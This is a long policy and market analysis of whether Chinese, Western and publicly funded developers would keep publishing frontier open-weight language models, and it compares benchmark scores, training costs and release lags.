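| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 318 | 23 | Investors, AI apps |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | 318 | 23 | Investors |
| Meituan | LongCat series | Not featured | Unknown | Food delivery |
| Baidu | Ernie series | Not featured | Unknown | Search advertising, cloud |
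| ByteDance | Seed-OSS series | Not featured | Unknown | Advertising, mostly in video apps |

By Raschka's figures, closed models took 84 days to climb 14 points on the same index, from 323 to 337. At that rate, Tencent would be roughly three months behind Moonshot, and the four below it perhaps four to four and a half months behind.

DeepSeek and Z.ai were no closer. DeepSeek's October model scored 324, GLM-5.3 scored 323 and Qwen3.8-Max, the last flagship Alibaba published, scored 318. If only one of those three companies stopped publishing, the open frontier would hardly change, because Tencent, Ant and Xiaomi already publish models about as good. If only Moonshot stopped, the next improvement might have to wait for a company three months behind it. In August, GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 within about four weeks, which suggested an extra lag of one month if Moonshot stopped. That estimate looks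 too low for December. GLM-5.4 might narrow the gap if Z.ai publishes its weights.

Moonshot's lead varies across other measures. On the separate Intelligence Index, which uses harder tests of long tasks, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points, Hy4 35, and the Xiaomi and Ant models 30 each. But the leaders were nearly tied in the Arena rankings that IT之家 reported on 23 November, which are based on people comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them: the older Kimi K3 had 1,488 points, Qwen3.8-Max 1,484 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,482. Businesses could easily replace Moonshot's models in a chatbot, but would probably find it harder to replace them in agents that work alone for hours.

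**Tencent** is the closest successor by score. TechNode reported that it published Hy4's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence 16 days after the launch. Tencent (2026) described the release as part of its commitment to "responsible open-source AI". It also had a more practical motive, because its models are less widely used abroad than Qwen or DeepSeek and its earlier geographic limits had put developers off. Tencent can afford to keep training, but it also runs a large cloud business, so it may come to see its flagship as Alibaba sees Qwen4-Max.

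**Xiaomi** has the best record of leading. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Xiaomi's final round of reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro took less than six days and cost about $2.62 million. That excludes the base model, but it is a small sum for a maker of phones and cars. Xiaomi releases the model under the MIT licence and charges $0.87 per million output tokens, about a seventeenth of the list price of Kimi K3. It can hardly be counting on API sales to pay for training, and it gains more if developers get used to its models and build tools that also work on its devices.

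**Ant**, the company behind Alipay, publishes the Ling models through its InclusionAI laboratory. Ling 3.1 Flash has 560 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing helps Ant recruit researchers and attract developers to a company better known for payments. However, Alibaba owns about a third of Ant, so the two may not decide entirely independently whether to keep publishing.

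**MiniMax** has led before, and its newest open model matches Qwen3.8-Max's score with less than a fifth of the parameters. It is a listed start-up with little income outside AI. Like Moonshot, it needs the publicity of open releases but faces pressure to charge for its models, so whatever drove Moonshot to stop releasing its best models could easily affect MiniMax too.

**StepFun**, a start-up in Shanghai, has the same score as MiniMax and similar reasons to publish. Its highest-scoring model is still a preview, so the finished version may do better. StepFun depends on investors, who could lose patience sooner than a profitable parent company would.

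**Meituan** released its first large LongCat model, with 560 billion parameters, under the MIT licence in 2025. It uses AI in its delivery business and has less to sell to outside developers, so it loses few customers by giving its models away. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the recent entry of companies from other industries to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash starting to build language models.

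**Baidu**, which was late to adopt open weights, has money from search and a cloud business, and it designs its own chips. Its models have not recently come close to the best open ones. That gives it a strong reason to publish, but its releases would be weaker replacements.

**ByteDance** could probably replace a leader most quickly, but it has the least reason to, because its Doubao chatbot already has a huge audience in China and its cloud business sells access to the best versions of its models. It has published smaller models but kept Seed-2.0-pro closed. *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (天天值得买, 2026) reports that Seed-2.0-pro ranked first among Chinese models on the SuperCLUE test in March 2026, with 71.53 points, less than one point behind GPT-5.4. The article is a repost on a Chinese portal, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

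Chips limit the whole group, and most of these companies say little about which chips they train on. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, cites a brokerage report that China's largest models are being fully adapted to domestic chips. Zhang reports that 16 chipmakers and developer communities, including Huawei's, supported MiniMax's H3 video model on its release day. Both claims may mostly concern running finished models, which is much easier than training them. TechNode's November report that Alibaba was training its next Qwen on its own chips is stronger evidence of training on domestic chips. Baidu might be able to do the same, but a start-up like StepFun has to buy or rent whatever chips it can get.

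A successor also needs other companies to offer its model. In late November, Artificial Analysis listed 18 services selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, 14 for MiniMax's model and four for Xiaomi's. For Hy4, Ling and Step 5, it listed only the developer's own service. Hy4's weights had been out for only days, so this may change quickly. But until an outside host offers these three models, a foreign company that won't send data to China can use them only by installing them itself.

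Rivals would not gain all the attention a leader gave up, because a company that withholds its flagship can keep publishing popular small models. By early December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, up from about 151,000 in the summer. The small Qwen3.8-27B had gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model.

### Whether companies with other income would publish for longer

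A company with a profitable business outside AI can give models away for years without earning anything from them, but a start-up can do so only while investors keep funding it. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Zhang, argues that a closed model is a product while an open one creates an ecosystem. If so, publishing models should suit companies that can earn money from the ecosystem, for instance by selling phones.

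Whether a company sells access to models is a better guide to whether it will stay open than its wealth is. Alibaba is far richer than Moonshot, yet Alibaba closed its flagship and Moonshot did not. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all run clouds, so an outside host that offers their models takes business from them. Xiaomi, Meituan and Ant mainly use models in products they already sell, so they lose much less when someone else hosts one. By this reasoning, those three should keep publishing the longest.

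They could also drop the work more easily. Models are MiniMax's main business but a side project for Meituan, which made a heavy loss in the third quarter of 2025 during a price war in food delivery. A parent company in that position can cut its AI budget without threatening its survival. Users would then stop getting new weights, just as they would if the company had closed its models to make money.

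Xiaomi is the best test so far of some people's expectation that a company will publish its models only until it leads, and it did the opposite. Its MiMo-V2-Pro, a closed model according to 天天值得买, was about 11 points behind ByteDance's model in SuperCLUE's March ranking. By September, Xiaomi had the best open model in the world and released it for anyone to download, use and sell.

But Xiaomi led only among open models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro tied with Grok 4.7, a closed model that xAI released the same day, and Anthropic and OpenAI had better ones. Customers who wanted the best model would have gone elsewhere even if Xiaomi had kept its model closed, so Xiaomi gave up very little revenue by publishing it. No Chinese company has yet had to decide whether to give away the best model, open or closed. If Xiaomi, Ant or Meituan gave away such a model, it would still have its income from phones, payments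 or deliveries, but it would give up far more revenue than it does now.

### How quickly a rival replaces a withheld flagship

The next flagship that a leading developer withholds will provide better evidence than any of these arguments. The relevant measure is the number of days between its launch as a service and the first open-weight model from another Chinese developer that matches its score on the same index. For Qwen4-Max the gap was roughly zero, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched on 23 November, could be the next case if its weights never appear.

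Moonshot would probably be the hardest developer to replace. Major improvements to the open frontier have recently come about 100 days apart, so if Moonshot withheld Kimi K4 and another developer released an open model that matched it within three months, most users would barely notice the change. If no open model matched it after six months, that would show that the open frontier had depended on Moonshot, despite the number of other companies releasing models.

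Rivals would have some help in catching up. As long as Moonshot sold access to the model, they could train on its answers, as Chinese developers have done with closed American models. They could also hire Moonshot's researchers. TechNode reported in November that Pragmatik Labs, a start-up founded by a former head of Qwen, had raised money at a valuation of $5 billion.

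## Whether American and European companies would fill the gap

On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which immediately became the leading American open-weight model. If Chinese releases ended, users would depend on companies like Amazon to keep releasing models of that quality. Several Western companies have enough computing power to do so, but some of the best equipped keep their strongest models closed.

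### Amazon Ergo

Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Amazon's own licence lets people run, fine-tune and modify the model for free if they follow an acceptable-use policy. Amazon also sells access on its cloud for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, compared with the $3 and $15 that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.

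Most of the scores in Amazon's launch post come from its own tests. For two benchmarks of professional work, however, it took every score from independent public leaderboards:

| Developer | Open-weight model | AutomationBench-AA | Briefcase-AA (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 1,672 |
| Amazon | Ergo | 70.0% | 1,615 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling 2 Small | 45.6% | 1,527 |
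| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 62.2% | 1,498 |
| Mistral | Large 4 | 57.8% | 1,347 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 49.7% | 1,281 |
| Reflection AI | Beam | 48.5% | 976 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.0% | 879 |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a 57-point lead means that Kimi K3.1 Pro would beat Ergo about 58% of the time, so the two are close on this kind of work. On AutomationBench-AA, Ergo finished slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It did much worse on long projects, scoring 20.5% in Amazon's private test of very long tasks, compared with 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2.

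Ergo scored 1,108 points on a third independent measure, the Agent Arena Index. It ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It was only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small.

Amazon says it published the weights because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of its models and chips, told the company's annual conference that customers wanted a competitive open model "from a partner they trust". Millward reports that these customers were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply.

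Amazon also sells cloud services and chips, so, like DeepSeek, it can give a model away and still compete on how well it runs the model. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first. A version Amazon is testing on its newest chips generates 2,200 tokens per second, more than five times the standard speed.

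However, releasing Ergo does not commit Amazon to publishing the weights of future models. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ergo is the first model from a team Amazon set up 11 months earlier, and that Amazon kept its previous Nova models closed. Amazon can also offer customisation without publishing weights. In December 2025, it launched Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data early in the training of a Nova model (Amazon, 2025).

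### Other companies that publish their best model

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. The model has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, renting those chips for two months would cost about $23 million. The whole project must have cost much more, since that figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Still, many Western companies could afford a training run of that size.

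Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but it made that comparison before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 28% for the preview three weeks earlier. When Amazon ran the same benchmark, Large 4 scored 30% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63%.

**Thinking Machines Lab**, an American start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first model, Inkling, in July. The model has 975 billion parameters (Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026)). The company launched Inkling 2 Small as a closed model on 5 November and promised to release the weights the following week, after outside safety tests (Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). It seems to have published them, since Amazon listed the model among its open-weight rivals on 1 December.

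If Amazon never published a successor to Ergo, the next in line would be Thinking Machines and Mistral, two developers of roughly equal strength. In Amazon's comparison, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small beat Mistral Large 4 on six of 12 benchmarks and lost on the other six. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, 18 points more than the small model it replaced, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). That put it just ahead of Xiaomi's best open model. A good open model can also bring Thinking Machines customers for Tinker, its service for customising models.

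Reflection AI, a start-up in New York, published the 501-billion-parameter Beam on 16 October. In the company's own tests, Beam performed about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Beam is less capable than the top Chinese models, but the company hopes to win business by finishing each task with fewer tokens (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

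Reflection has far more money than Beam's scores suggest. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports a valuation of $25 billion, deals for $7.3 billion of computing, and partnerships with the US Departments of Energy and War. Reflection signed the computing deals in June and July, too late to have helped much with Beam, so its next model will be a better test of what the company can do.

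**Nvidia** gains when anyone runs a large model on its chips, and it does not sell a stronger closed model of its own. But Nemotron 3 Ultra, its entry in Amazon's comparison, came last on both independent benchmarks. Nemotron was still the most used American model on OpenRouter in early October, in sixth place, according to Forlini. Nvidia could afford to train a much better model, but giving one away would take business from closed developers, which are some of its largest customers.

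**Arcee**, a much smaller American start-up, published the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January 2026. Amazon did not include it in the comparison.

### The limit set by a closed flagship

Meta, OpenAI and Google also publish weights, but each sells a stronger model that it keeps closed. The change of direction that Chen (2026) describes in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* was only partial. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open in October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it says is more capable, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Meta does not appear to have published Muse Wonder's weights.

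OpenAI did something similar in August 2025. The larger of its two gpt-oss models performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). Two days after publishing them, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model, and it does not seem to have published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss since.

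Google's open Gemma models are smaller still. The Gemma 4 model that Mistral used in its October safety comparison has 31 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth as many as Ergo. A model that size suits someone with a single graphics card and competes little with Google's paid Gemini models.

These companies have a financial reason to hold back their best models. If OpenAI published a model as good as its flagship, other companies could host it and undercut OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI would lose little revenue by publishing a weaker model, especially if someone else already gives away one that is just as good. A company with a closed flagship can therefore publish models up to roughly the level of the best free rival without losing much revenue. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open fits that pattern.

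Computing power is therefore a poor guide to what a company will publish. Google and OpenAI have vastly more than Mistral, yet neither has published anything close to Large 4. In Amazon's comparison, the three Western models with the highest Briefcase-AA ratings all came from companies that don't sell a stronger closed model. Not having a closed model to protect seems to help, but Beam and Nemotron show that it is not enough to produce a strong model.

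Amazon has mixed incentives, because it sells Claude on its cloud and owns part of Anthropic. If a future Ergo matched Claude, Amazon would lose some of its Claude revenue and might hurt its investment in Anthropic. But it keeps everything customers pay it for Ergo and has to share what they pay for Claude. DeSantis told the conference that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models, so Amazon has not yet had to choose between the two.

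### What would change if Chinese releases ended

Demand for Western open models would almost certainly rise, because businesses using open models would need another source of upgrades. Businesses were already moving to open models. According to Millward, open models from all countries handled 7.3% of the tokens passing through a Databricks model-routing service in July and 30.9% in November.

Many of these companies' customers would not be satisfied with a closed model. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral was pitching Large 4 to businesses that feared losing access to closed AI, as had happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, makes the same argument more strongly: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model,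 Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Both companies sell customers control over their own AI, so they would find it hard to stop publishing weights.

The number of new entrants also supports the optimistic view. Between mid-July and early December 2026, five Western companies published large models, and three of them, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Amazon, did so for the first time. Thinking Machines and Mistral say they trained theirs from scratch, so they would not need new Chinese weights as a base, although they could still lose a useful source of training examples.

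However, companies would also give up more revenue by publishing. Suppose Amazon could charge only $3 per million output tokens for a closed successor to Ergo, because a free Chinese model was about as good. It would lose little by publishing the weights. If it could charge $6 without that rival, publishing would lose it up to $3 on every million tokens it sold, since other hosts would push the price back down. This incentive to keep models closed would grow slowly, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain free. By the summer of 2027, Kimi would be far enough behind the best closed models to put much less pressure on prices.

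American companies would also feel less pressure to respond to rivals. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* describes gpt-oss as a move to compete with Meta's Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. Without new Chinese models, OpenAI and Google would have less reason to release open models, and Meta could wait longer to release an open version of a closed flagship.

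Even companies that publish their best models might change their minds. Mistral kept its Medium 3 model closed in 2025, although it was already selling itself as the European alternative. Both Mistral and Thinking Machines launched their autumn models as services before publishing the weights. Either could extend that delay from weeks to months if customers were willing to pay.

The demand argument seems stronger for companies that sell something besides access to a model, such as Amazon, which sells cloud computing, and Nvidia, which sells chips. The price argument is stronger for OpenAI, Google and, to a lesser extent, Meta. If Chinese releases ended, Western companies would therefore probably keep releasing new open models, though not every company able to build them would do so. Some of the companies still releasing them would be start-ups that rely on investors.

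### A successor to Ergo

The best test is whether, by 1 December 2027, an American company releases an open-weight model that is no more than 175 days behind the closed frontier on its release day. That is how far behind Raschka put Ergo on the day its weights came out.

The score needed to pass the test will keep rising. By Raschka's figures, the best closed model in early December 2026 scored 368 on the Progress Index and Ergo scored 323. A successor to Ergo released on 1 June 2027 would have to score more than 368, a gain of over 45 points in six months. Closed models gained almost exactly that much between June and December 2026. A model that improved on Ergo by only 20 or 30 points would fail the test, even though it would be the best American open-weight model yet.

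If Amazon released the weights of its next flagship and sold no stronger closed model, Ergo would look like the start of a policy. If it kept the flagship closed and released only a smaller version openly, it would have joined Meta, OpenAI and Google in holding back its best model, and frontier open-weight models from outside China would come mainly from Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection.

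If an American company kept up with Ergo's pace while Chinese developers were still publishing, the result would be less conclusive, because Chinese competition might be the reason for it. A failure would be more informative, because if no American company kept up while free Chinese rivals were pushing it to publish, one would probably not do so after those rivals stopped.

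## Whether public, academic and national projects could serve as a backstop

Universities, research institutes and governments also publish open-weight models. They depend less on sales than companies do, so some of them might serve as a backstop by continuing to publish when companies have no reason to.

A backstop could aim to keep some capable open model available, or to keep open models close to the closed frontier. The first aim is much easier, partly because copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro will keep working whatever Moonshot does. But those copies will go out of date, and some organisations refuse to use Chinese models. In late 2026, public projects could partly meet the first aim, but only South Korea's government had a budget that might be large enough for the second.

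### Projects in Europe, the United States and elsewhere

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus* describes it as a blueprint for a "sovereign" model, one that a state funds to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, also handles images and audio. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, but Liip, a Zurich agency, told Swissinfo that it had not yet found the model good enough for client projects (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

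In the United States, the nonprofit research institute Ai2 makes the Olmo models, the largest of which have 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded it $152 million in 2025, including $77 million from Nvidia, and the first new chips came online in May 2026. In October Ai2 released software for training large mixture-of-experts models. It may be preparing a much bigger Olmo, but its announcements from August to November included no new flagship language model.

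The European Union's main project, OpenEuroLLM, has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. After a year it had trained only small research models with 2 billion parameters. In *First year progress and next steps* (2026), OpenEuroLLM promised an 8-billion-parameter model next, then a larger one, and said that getting more computing power was a significant challenge. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a 22-billion-parameter model from a separate European group. All of these models are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

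MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, publishes the K2 Think models through its Institute of Foundation Models. India's government has supplied chips to the start-up Sarvam, whose 30-billion-parameter model appears in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a survey of early 2026 releases. Japan's National Institute of Informatics published a 172-billion-parameter model at the end of 2024. Neither India nor Japan has yet produced one of the leading open-weight models.

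### South Korea's tournament

South Korea started a competition in June 2025 to build a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign developer. The government gave each team chips, data and money for researchers, and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months until two remained. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million.

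The four teams in the second round published their models in July 2026. In August they had these scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026):

| Team | Model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | Advanced |
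| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The government wanted a model with 95% of the performance of the world's best. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that this would have required a score above 57, because the leading closed models scored 61 to 63.

Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, trained Motif 3 from scratch on 768 Nvidia B200 chips, the same number the government was lending each team. The computing cost about $15 million, including experiments. Kan and colleagues called the model the best non-Chinese open model in the world on 1 September, before Meta, Mistral and Amazon published theirs.

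The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. Kan and colleagues report that benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points and that Motif came last with both the expert reviewers and the test users. They also object that the user tests were not blind. The ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, the ministry had asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had trained its model to the test, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Both sides could be right, since a model can do well on hard benchmarks and still be awkward to use.

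### The lag of the best public models

Motif 3's lag runs from the day a closed model first scored 47. yaroslavvb's data from June show that GPT-5.4 had reached 51, and Epoch AI dates that model to 5 March 2026, so some closed model had passed 47 by then at the latest. The finished Motif 3 came out on 12 August, 29 days after a test version, according to Opper's *Motif 3*. It was therefore at least 160 days behind on release. By 3 December it was at least 273 days behind, compared with 177 for Amazon's Ergo and 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. (Those two figures come from a different index, so the comparison is rough.)

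Motif 3 looks weaker on long office projects. Opper lists its rating on the Briefcase benchmark as 992, about the same as the rating for Reflection's Beam in Amazon's comparison. If the models took the same version of the test, Kimi K3.1 Pro would beat Motif 3 about 98% of the time.

The fully open models from universities and institutes are much further behind. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that its first version trailed the best American models by about two years at launch. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Leaderboard* lists no score on the current Intelligence Index for Apertus, Olmo 3.1 or K2 Think V2, so their lags cannot be calculated the same way.

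### Computing compared with Kimi

A lack of computing power does not explain all of that gap. The table's figures for training operations are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb, except for Kimi K2.5, where the figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
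| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

Apertus took slightly more computing than Kimi K2.5, the best open model on Epoch's index when it came out in January 2026, so more chips alone would not have made Apertus as good as Kimi. Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, while Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design for Kimi spreads similar computing over about a trillion parameters. The Swiss team also gave about 40% of its training data to languages other than English, and used only public data that it could document and that met copyright requirements. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data and so reduces performance somewhat. Moonshot has also put far more work into post-training.

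### The cost of matching Kimi K3.1 Pro

A public project that wanted a base model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro's could estimate the bill for computing as follows:

1. A B200 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations take about 5.9 million chip-hours.
2. The Korean ministry puts the rent for 1,000 B200s at about 40 billion won for six months. That is about $30 million, or $6.80 per chip-hour, so the final training run would cost about $40 million.
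3. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If the final run is the other 18%, the total comes to about $220 million.

The whole award from NSF and Nvidia would cover about two thirds of that. The estimate also leaves out salaries, and post-training at Moonshot's scale would add a lot. South Korea has budgeted 800 billion won, nearly $600 million, for training data alone in its next project. A project that trained a new base model every six months would spend about $440 million a year on computing, even if the models got no larger.

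Accepting a less capable model saves a great deal of money. Motif spent about $15 million rather than $220 million and ended up some months behind the Chinese developers. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major state could afford to do the same. That seems right if the goal is only a usable model, though expertise like Motif's may be harder to obtain than chips.

### Training data, code and checkpoints

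Public projects often publish more than weights. Ai2 released Olmo 3 with all its training data and code, its training logs, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training (Interconnects' *Olmo 3*). Artificial Analysis gives Olmo, Apertus and K2 Think V2 the same openness score, 89. Companies rarely publish this much. Liesenfeld (2025) complained that Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 but kept its training data secret.

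Outsiders can't rebuild Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they could retrain Olmo without a faulty or unlawful part of its data, or go back to an early checkpoint and train it differently from there. They could also use its recipe to train a larger model. AI Singapore chose Apertus as the base for one of its own models because it needed to know exactly what data Apertus had been trained on.

Published experiments save later projects money too. If Ai2's logs let another team skip half of its exploratory work, the $220 million would fall to about $130 million. OpenEuroLLM has helped build a permissively licensed training dataset that matched or beat well-known datasets with less certain rights. These savings would matter most after a closure, when fewer companies would be publishing anything to learn from. However, results from small models do not always hold for models a hundred times larger.

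Other public models rely on a company's weights. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for all 24 official EU languages, and Slator (2026) reported that it builds on Mixtral, which Mistral had published more than two years earlier. Such a project can only adapt what companies have already released. The Korean government tried to avoid this dependence by disqualifying the internet company Naver for using parts of Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound.

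### Whether public funding is safer

A public project does not have to earn back its training costs, so it has little commercial reason to stop releasing its models. The Chinese government also cannot order a Swiss university to stop. But a public project's funding can run out or go elsewhere.

South Korea changed course within 16 months. By late September 2026 the government had spent 200 billion won (about $150 million) on the tournament, according to a Herald Economy headline (*2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란*, 2026). It was also reviewing whether to hold the final round (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026), but then decided to go ahead. The two winners expected 1,000 chips each throughout 2027, but reports of the vice minister's briefing on 2 October disagree about whether they will get them in the form originally promised.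 Motif, which had the highest benchmark score, gets no special support, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave the country to find money and chips.

Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public research computing, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, admits that people argue about this. OpenEuroLLM won more than 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). If all the chips were H100-class, that would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, three quarters of the estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But some of the supercomputers have older chips, and the hours have to cover experiments as well as the final models.

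Security policy is a bigger threat, at least to the release of a strong model. South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said in August that leading countries increasingly treat AI models as national security assets, and in October he described a Korean frontier model the same way. Kan and colleagues heard that expert reviewers in the tournament worried about Motif's technology going abroad through foreign investors, although the rules required every team to publish that technology. A government that thinks this way about a model scoring 47 might well refuse to publish one that could find flaws in critical software.

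States have also attached commercial conditions to the models they release. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 180B in 2023 under a licence that required companies to get permission before selling hosted access, much as Moonshot's licence does now.

Public projects are therefore a better backstop against some triggers than others. They would probably survive companies closing their models or China banning releases. But after a serious misuse incident, the governments that fund them would be under pressure to restrict open weights. Nobody has a security reason to restrict Apertus or Olmo today, mainly because they are so far behind the best models.

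### South Korea's plan for a pooled project

The largest current proposal for shared development is the Korean government's frontier AI project, due to begin in March 2027. It would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) instead of spreading small grants among competing teams. Of that, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest for data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Participating companies must match the money, possibly through a jointly owned company. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete as an equal with American firms but thought Korea could come close to China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

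Ten thousand chips would be plenty for that. Even if they were only as fast as the older B200, they could supply the 33 million chip-hours in the $220 million estimate in four and a half months. Time is a harder problem. If the project produced a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro in March 2028, a year after starting, it would be 18 months behind, because a closed model first reached that level in September 2026. To be only six months behind, as Ergo was at its release, it would have to match the best closed model of September 2027.

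Critics in Korea have raised other objections. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds and doubts that the older programme would still be needed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", and warns against paying twice for the same data.

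With private funds, the project could reach 16 trillion won, nearly $12 billion. In parliament, the opposition member Park Jeong-ha objected that a company with that much capital could become a monopoly for a favoured few, and that raising 11 trillion won of it privately might put pressure on businesses (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the government had dropped an earlier plan to give the work to the tournament's two winners. He said it would hold an open competition and buy shares instead of giving grants, to avoid favouring particular companies.

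Buying shares may protect taxpayers, but it gives the state and its partners a financial reason to keep the weights private, because a model that anyone can host earns less. The government wants to share those earnings with the public. The existing tournament required teams to publish their models, but the ministry does not appear to have said whether the frontier project will also require this.

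The ministry planned to invite applications once parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose participants around February, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. If the conditions require the winner to publish its best model's weights, South Korea will have the first public project with both the money and the duty to act as a backstop near the frontier. Without that requirement, the project could still give Korea a strong model of its own, but users elsewhere might have nothing to download.
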